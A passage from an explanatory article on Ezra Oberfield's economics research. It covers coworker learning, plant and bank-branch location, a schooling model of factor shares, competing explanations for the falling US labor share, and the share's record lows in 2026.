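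To value the learning, Jarosch and colleagues assume a competitive labor market, in which people accept lower wages for a job that will teach them more, and those who teach their coworkers well earn extra. They start with a guess about how much people learn from coworkers who know more or less than they do. With that guess, they infer each person's knowledge from the wages of the whole team. They then check whether knowledge grew by the next year as the guess implied, and revise the guess until it matches the growth they infer.

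By this method, learning makes up 4 percent of total compensation (wages plus the value of what people learn) when only coworkers in the same occupation are counted, and 9 percent when everyone at the establishment is. With the broader definition, learning makes up 16 percent of compensation for the least knowledgeable tenth of workers and almost nothing for the most knowledgeable tenth. Wages therefore exaggerate inequality, since the variance of log total compensation is a fifth to a third lower than that of log wages.

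The main weakness is the assumption of a competitive market. If a profitable firm shares its profits with its staff, the model wrongly counts the extra pay as knowledge. The layoff results suggest that profit-sharing doesn't fully explain the wage pattern, but the 4 to 9 percent estimate still depends on the assumption. Jarosch and colleagues worked out how to relax the assumption but lacked the data to do so.

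### Where firms put plants and branches

A firm that opens another plant gets closer to some of its customers, but it has to pay for the plant and manage it, and the new plant will take some sales from the old ones. With 100 possible sites, the firm has more than 10^30 combinations to compare. In *Plants in Space* (2024), Oberfield, Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues use results from discrete geometry to solve a limiting case in which these trade-offs are purely local.

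Oberfield and colleagues then compare the theory's predictions with records that follow US establishments over time. Their main finding is that productive firms have more plants than less productive firms in dense places with high rents, and fewer in sparse places with low rents. Where both kinds of firm are present, the productive ones also run larger plants, after accounting for how many they have. The local simplification probably suits a coffee chain better than a manufacturer with three factories, where the location of each factory affects the best location for the others.

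Banking is a useful case because the law used to limit where American banks could open branches. BFI reports that over 40 years, the number of branches rose by 50 percent while the number of banks fell by 40 percent. According to *Banks in Space*, large banks concentrated in the densest markets but later spread to more marginal ones, where deposits were plentiful relative to the demand for loans. The deposits let them borrow less from the wholesale market, where money costs more. "Scalable Expertise" (2025) traces the growth of firms to standardization instead.

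## Explaining the fall in labor's share of income

In the schooling model that reconciles balanced growth with ever-cheaper machines, rising education keeps the labor share constant. Oberfield, Grossman, Helpman and Sampson then studied how slower growth would affect that share. In a 2017 working paper, "The Productivity Slowdown and the Declining Labor Share", they calibrated a version of the model to the early postwar United States and found that a one-percentage-point slowdown in the annual growth of income per person could account for between half and all of the fall in the US labor share.

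### Slower growth and longer schooling

A student gives up wages now for higher wages later, so the decision to stay in school depends on how the interest rate compares with the growth of wages. When technology improves more slowly, both fall. In the model the long-run interest rate is

*r* = ρ + η*g*

where *g* is the growth of income per person, ρ measures impatience, and η measures how reluctant people are to move consumption from one year to another. If η is 2 and growth falls by one point because workers' productivity is improving more slowly, the interest rate falls by two points and wage growth by one. Future wages are then worth more today, and people want more schooling than they otherwise would at the same level of technology.

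Schooling raises the demand for capital relative to labor, so extra schooling lowers the labor share if the elasticity of substitution is below 1.

For a slowdown of this kind, the model's equations imply that the ratio of capital's income to labor's rises by

(η − 1) × slowdown × (ṡ / γ_K)

where ṡ is the yearly rise in years of schooling and γ_K is the rate of capital-augmenting progress. Suppose schooling rises by a tenth of a year each year, γ_K is 2 percent and capital's share starts at 35 percent. A one-point slowdown then lowers the labor share by about 2 points if η is 2 and by about 4 if η is 3. If η is 1, the interest rate and wage growth fall equally and the labor share does not move.

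The published version, *Endogenous Education and Long-Run Factor Shares* (Grossman, Helpman and colleagues, 2021), moves the calibration to an online appendix and concentrates on proving the direction of the effect. In the appendix, a one-point slowdown in labor productivity growth raises capital's share by "several percentage points". Slower capital-augmenting or labor-augmenting progress lowers the long-run labor share whenever η is above 1. Most estimates put η above 1, and most put the elasticity of substitution below 1. The weak point is the strength of the complementarity between capital and skill, which determines the size of the effect. Grossman and colleagues call estimates of it perhaps the "most pressing need" for further work.

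The 2021 article also gives a reason to doubt estimates of the elasticity of substitution that exceed 1. In its model, people choose more schooling when capital gets cheaper, and the extra schooling raises capital's share of income. An economist who ignores schooling will attribute the whole change in capital's share to cheaper capital. If the true elasticity is 0.6 and capital's share is 35 percent, a 10 percent fall in the cost of capital should lower that share by 1.4 percentage points. If extra schooling adds 2.3 points at the same time, the share rises by 0.9 points, and the economist will infer an elasticity of about 1.25. Karabarbounis and Neiman reached that same estimate without controlling for schooling, although nobody has shown that schooling had an effect this large in their data.

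Schooling need not have grown faster after productivity slowed. Slower capital-augmenting progress raises the amount of schooling people want at a given level of technology, but it also makes that amount grow more slowly over time.

Causation is harder to establish. Grossman and colleagues cite Charpe, Bridji and McAdam, who found that the labor share in the United States, Britain and France has moved in long cycles since the late 1800s and has tended to be higher when incomes grew faster. This fits the model but does not show that schooling links growth to the labor share. Other economists have built models in which a one-time advance in information technology causes a productivity slowdown some years later. If the same advance also lowered the labor share directly, the slowdown would be another effect of the advance, not the cause of the lower labor share.

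### How large was the fall?

The slowdown is one of many proposed explanations. In their review, *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, Grossman and Oberfield (2022) note that a Google Scholar search for "labor share" and "decline" returns more than 12,000 works from a single decade. They also note that economists disagree about the size of the decline. In the official US series for nonfarm businesses, labor's share fell by about 8 percentage points from its peak in the 1950s, mostly after 2000. In nonfinancial corporations, it fell by 6 to 7 points between the 1980s and the 2010s.

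Part of the disagreement is about depreciation, the yearly loss of value as equipment wears out. If the bakery with $300,000 of income pays its staff $180,000 and its ovens lose $30,000 of value a year, labor's share is 60 percent of gross income and 67 percent of net income, which subtracts depreciation. If the owner then buys computerized ovens that lose $43,500 a year and the staff's pay falls to $171,000, labor's share of gross income drops to 57 percent, but its share of net income stays at 67 percent. The US economy has similarly shifted toward software and computers, which lose value quickly. Benjamin Bridgman and Matthew Rognlie both find that labor's share of net income, though low, is within its historical range.

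The measured labor share also depends on how software is counted. US statisticians used to treat a firm's software as an intermediate input, like flour, and now treat it as an investment, like an oven. If the bakery spent $20,000 of its $300,000 on software, the old rules would leave $280,000 of income and a labor share of 64 percent instead of 60. Under the old rules, the national labor share looks low but not unprecedented.

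Self-employed income mixes wages and profit, and no record separates the two. Michael Elsby and colleagues attribute about a third of the apparent decline in the US labor share to the official method of dividing this income, combined with a fall in self-employment. Studying only corporations avoids this problem, but changes in tax law have encouraged corporate owners to relabel their pay as profit. One estimate is that this relabeling lowered the corporate labor share by 1.6 percentage points.

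Grossman and Oberfield conclude that, by any of these measures, the US labor share is well below its level in the 1970s and 1980s, and they treat this decline as the fact to explain.

### Five families of explanation

**Technology.** Karabarbounis and Neiman attribute about half of the global decline to cheaper investment goods. Besides the doubts about their elasticity, this explanation does not fit the timing well, since investment goods also got cheaper from the 1950s to the 1970s, when the labor share was stable.

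Other technological explanations depend on differences between firms. David Autor and colleagues argue that new technology has favored "superstar" firms, which pay out less of their revenue in wages. In US manufacturing, Matthias Kehrig and Nicolas Vincent found that the labor share of the median plant rose between 1967 and 2012, and that the whole decline came from plants whose labor share fell as they grew. In a model fitted to French firms, however, cheaper computing moved business toward large firms with low labor shares but raised the labor share inside each firm, and the overall share did not fall.

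Grossman and Oberfield object that some economists use "automation" to mean that firms have more machines, while others use it to mean that firms have adopted new technologies. Firms choose how many machines to buy, so having more of them cannot be the original cause of the fall in labor's share. Robots are easier to study because firms record buying them. Danish, French and Spanish firms that adopted robots generally expanded while paying a smaller share of their revenue or costs to workers. German districts more exposed to robots did not lose jobs overall, but their labor share fell relative to other districts. In the United States, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that wages and employment fell in more exposed areas relative to the rest, but they had no local figures for the labor share.

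**Globalization.** Elsby and colleagues found that industries facing larger increases in imports tended to have larger falls in their labor share. Autor and colleagues found no such pattern for imports from China in manufacturing. China may have lowered the labor share in another way, by pushing up the price of raw materials. If firms cannot easily use less material, they spend more on it and have less left for wages.

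One possible explanation is that firms gained market power. Simcha Barkai estimated that capital's share of US income fell along with labor's between 1984 and 2014, while the share going to pure profit rose by 13.5 percentage points. Firms own most of their equipment, so he had to infer what it cost them from interest rates. Karabarbounis and Neiman point out that the same method gives even higher profits before the late 1970s than today. Jan De Loecker and colleagues estimated that the average markup of price over marginal cost rose from 21 percent in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016, but the rise is much smaller if marketing and management count as variable costs. It is also unclear whether customers have fewer firms to choose from, since several studies find that concentration rose nationally but fell locally as chains moved into more towns.

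**Bargaining power of workers.** Union membership in the US private sector fell from about a third of workers in the 1950s to 6 percent in 2019, and labor's share has tended to be higher in states with more union members. Employers might also pay less where workers have few alternatives. But most studies find that local concentration of employers has fallen over the last few decades, so this could explain a decline in labor's share only if employers had become more powerful in some other way.

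**Age and education.** Older workers change jobs less often, which may let employers pay them less than they produce. Andrew Glover and Jacob Short calculate that this accounts for 59 percent of the decline in labor's share in the US since 1980. The productivity-slowdown hypothesis also belongs in this group because it works through schooling.

These families of explanations overlap. Computing that helps large firms most will also give them more market power, so the review attributes the fall to both technology and market power.

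### Why comparing firms can mislead

Much of this evidence comes from cross-sections, which compare many firms, industries or places at one time. Grossman and Oberfield show why even a sound comparison can lead to a wrong conclusion about the national labor share. For example, even if the labor share fell most in the industries with the most robots, robots may not have lowered the national share.

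Suppose a new technique makes every worker at one firm 10 percent more productive, and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. The firm can now do the same work with fewer people, and it is too small to affect market wages. Its labor income falls by about 5 percent relative to its capital income, which lowers a labor share of 65 percent to about 64 percent. If every firm adopts the technique, they compete for workers and wages rise by 10 percent in the long run, which brings the labor share back to 65 percent everywhere. Comparing firms that adopted the technique with firms that did not would show a real difference, but it would miss the wage increase because all of them pay it.

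The error can be large. Autor and Anna Salomons compared industries in 19 countries and attributed to automation a fall of about 7 points in the labor share between 1970 and 2007, from a starting level of 67 percent. In their regression, each 1 percent of productivity growth goes with a fall of 0.58 percent in an industry's labor share. Grossman and Oberfield calculate that progress of the kind in the example would produce a fall of 0.54 percent if the elasticity and the labor share are both about 0.65, even though such progress has no long-run effect on the national labor share. Autor and Salomons would therefore have found nearly the same result if the true effect were zero.

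This calculation assumes that investment eventually brings the return on capital back to its old level, so workers receive the whole gain. If the return stayed higher, some of the fall in labor's share would remain.

Oberfield and Raval avoid this error in their work on manufacturing by using the cross-section only to estimate the elasticity and bringing in the national change in wages separately.

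### Explaining the fall several times over

Added together, the published explanations account for three or four times the actual fall. Glover and Short account for 59 percent of it, Barkai claims that rising concentration explains most of it, and Oberfield's own 2017 slowdown paper accounts for half or more. These three alone total well over 100 percent.

Grossman and Oberfield offer two reasons why studies of the decline in labor's share collectively explain more than the whole decline. The first is that most studies measure proximate causes, such as markups or robot purchases, which may share an underlying cause. If cheaper computing leads large firms both to replace workers and to raise their markups, a study of automation and a study of market power can each count the same loss. The second reason is publication bias. Economists looking for the cause of a decline may drop a project if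 they find something that raised the labor share, and journal editors may be less interested in such a result.

In a column summarizing the review, Grossman and Oberfield also suggest that many of the proposed causes may have had real effects that other forces later offset. They doubt it was luck that the labor share stayed roughly stable for more than a century despite large changes in technology and the mix of industries.

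They describe two main forces that could push labor's share back. The first is invention. In Acemoglu's theory, inventors concentrate on saving whichever input has become expensive, so a rise in capital's share leads to inventions that use less capital. In related theories, inventors create new tasks that only people can do. The second force is schooling, because workers train for skills that have become scarce. Neither would show up in a cross-section, because new inventions and better-educated workers are available to every firm. Grossman and colleagues had raised a problem with Acemoglu's theory a year earlier. It implies that capital-augmenting progress should eventually stop, yet the price of capital goods has kept falling.

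The review therefore considers a continuing decline unlikely, but it also says that economists "still do not have a firm grip on why" the share fell, or on whether the fall is permanent. Its forecast thus relies heavily on the share's long record of stability, which is weaker evidence after the fall since 2000. Even if the share stabilizes, workers may not regain what they lost. In the schooling model, a permanent slowdown reduces the labor share to a lower level, where it remains.

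### Record lows in 2026

The column reported that the labor share in US nonfarm businesses had recovered from about 56 percent in 2013 to about 58 percent in 2020. Grossman and Oberfield took this as a sign that the record since 2000 "should not be viewed too pessimistically."

The recovery did not last. For the same sector, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported a labor share of 53.7 percent in the first quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The share fell further in the second quarter, according to the bureau's *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. In its next release, the bureau reported 53.0 percent for the third quarter and again called it the lowest on record, which implies that it had revised the second-quarter figure upward. Revisions also make comparisons with the column's older figures approximate.

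A different measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of US gross domestic income, was 49.6 percent in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the first year since 1929 with that share below half. This measure leaves out what the self-employed earn from their work, so its level is not comparable with the Bureau's.

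Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist at S&P Global, disputes that the latest decline is real. He notes in Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) that the official measure counts taxes on production and imports as part of business income, although they go to the government rather than to workers or owners. If the bakery collects $10,000 in new import duties through its prices, its measured income rises to $310,000 and its labor share falls from 60 to 58 percent, even though staff and owners still divide the same $300,000 in the same way. US customs duties have risen sharply. When he excludes all taxes on production and imports, Prakken finds no fall in the labor share between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the first quarter of 2026, when the official share was 53.7 percent.

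Prakken's correction is standard. Karabarbounis (2023), in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, treats these taxes equivalently and still finds the US labor share in 2022 at its lowest since the Great Depression. Prakken's own series falls by about 8 points between 2000 and 2022, so the correction casts doubt on the decline of the last few years but not on the longer one. On Prakken's measure the share has stopped falling, as the review expected, but has not recovered, while on the official measure it has kept falling. His data end before the second quarter, so they don't show what has happened since.

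Official figures also count against the slowdown hypothesis, but only weakly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts productivity growth at 2.2 percent a year from late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, which does not look like a slump. Seven years of data are a weak test because the model compares long-run growth paths and schooling takes decades to change.

Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains behind the decline in the official measure of labor's share came mostly from older automation, cost cutting and investment, before AI had much effect. He says in *'I don't think there's a floor'* (Roytburg, 2026) that labor's share could keep dropping while a small number of firms capture the gains. His view is nearly the opposite of the review's forecast.

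### Oberfield on automation and AI

Oberfield's published views on automation mostly concern what economists can infer from the evidence. Grossman and colleagues write that robots often replace less-skilled workers but need more-skilled ones to operate them, so the spread of robots is bound to change how income is divided between the two groups.

Oberfield's one clear remark on AI is a brief one in a column with Grossman. They wrote that recent advances in information technology and AI "might be more capital-biased than past forms of technological progress." Such a bias would make these advances more likely to lower the labor share, but they did not estimate the effect in the column.

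Oberfield also commented on *Resolving the automation paradox*, a paper about AI and wages by Autor and Kausik (2026), who thank him and several other economists. They argue that in a competitive economy automation can raise average wages while lowering the labor share, because output per worker may grow by more than workers' share of it shrinks. They estimate that this would happen in the United States and eleven other industrialized countries, though not if the labor share were falling because firms had gained market power. The acknowledgment does not show whether Oberfield agrees.

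In his work on production, growth and the labor share, Oberfield takes no position on the risks of AI or how governments should regulate it, and he does not appear to have commented publicly on either.
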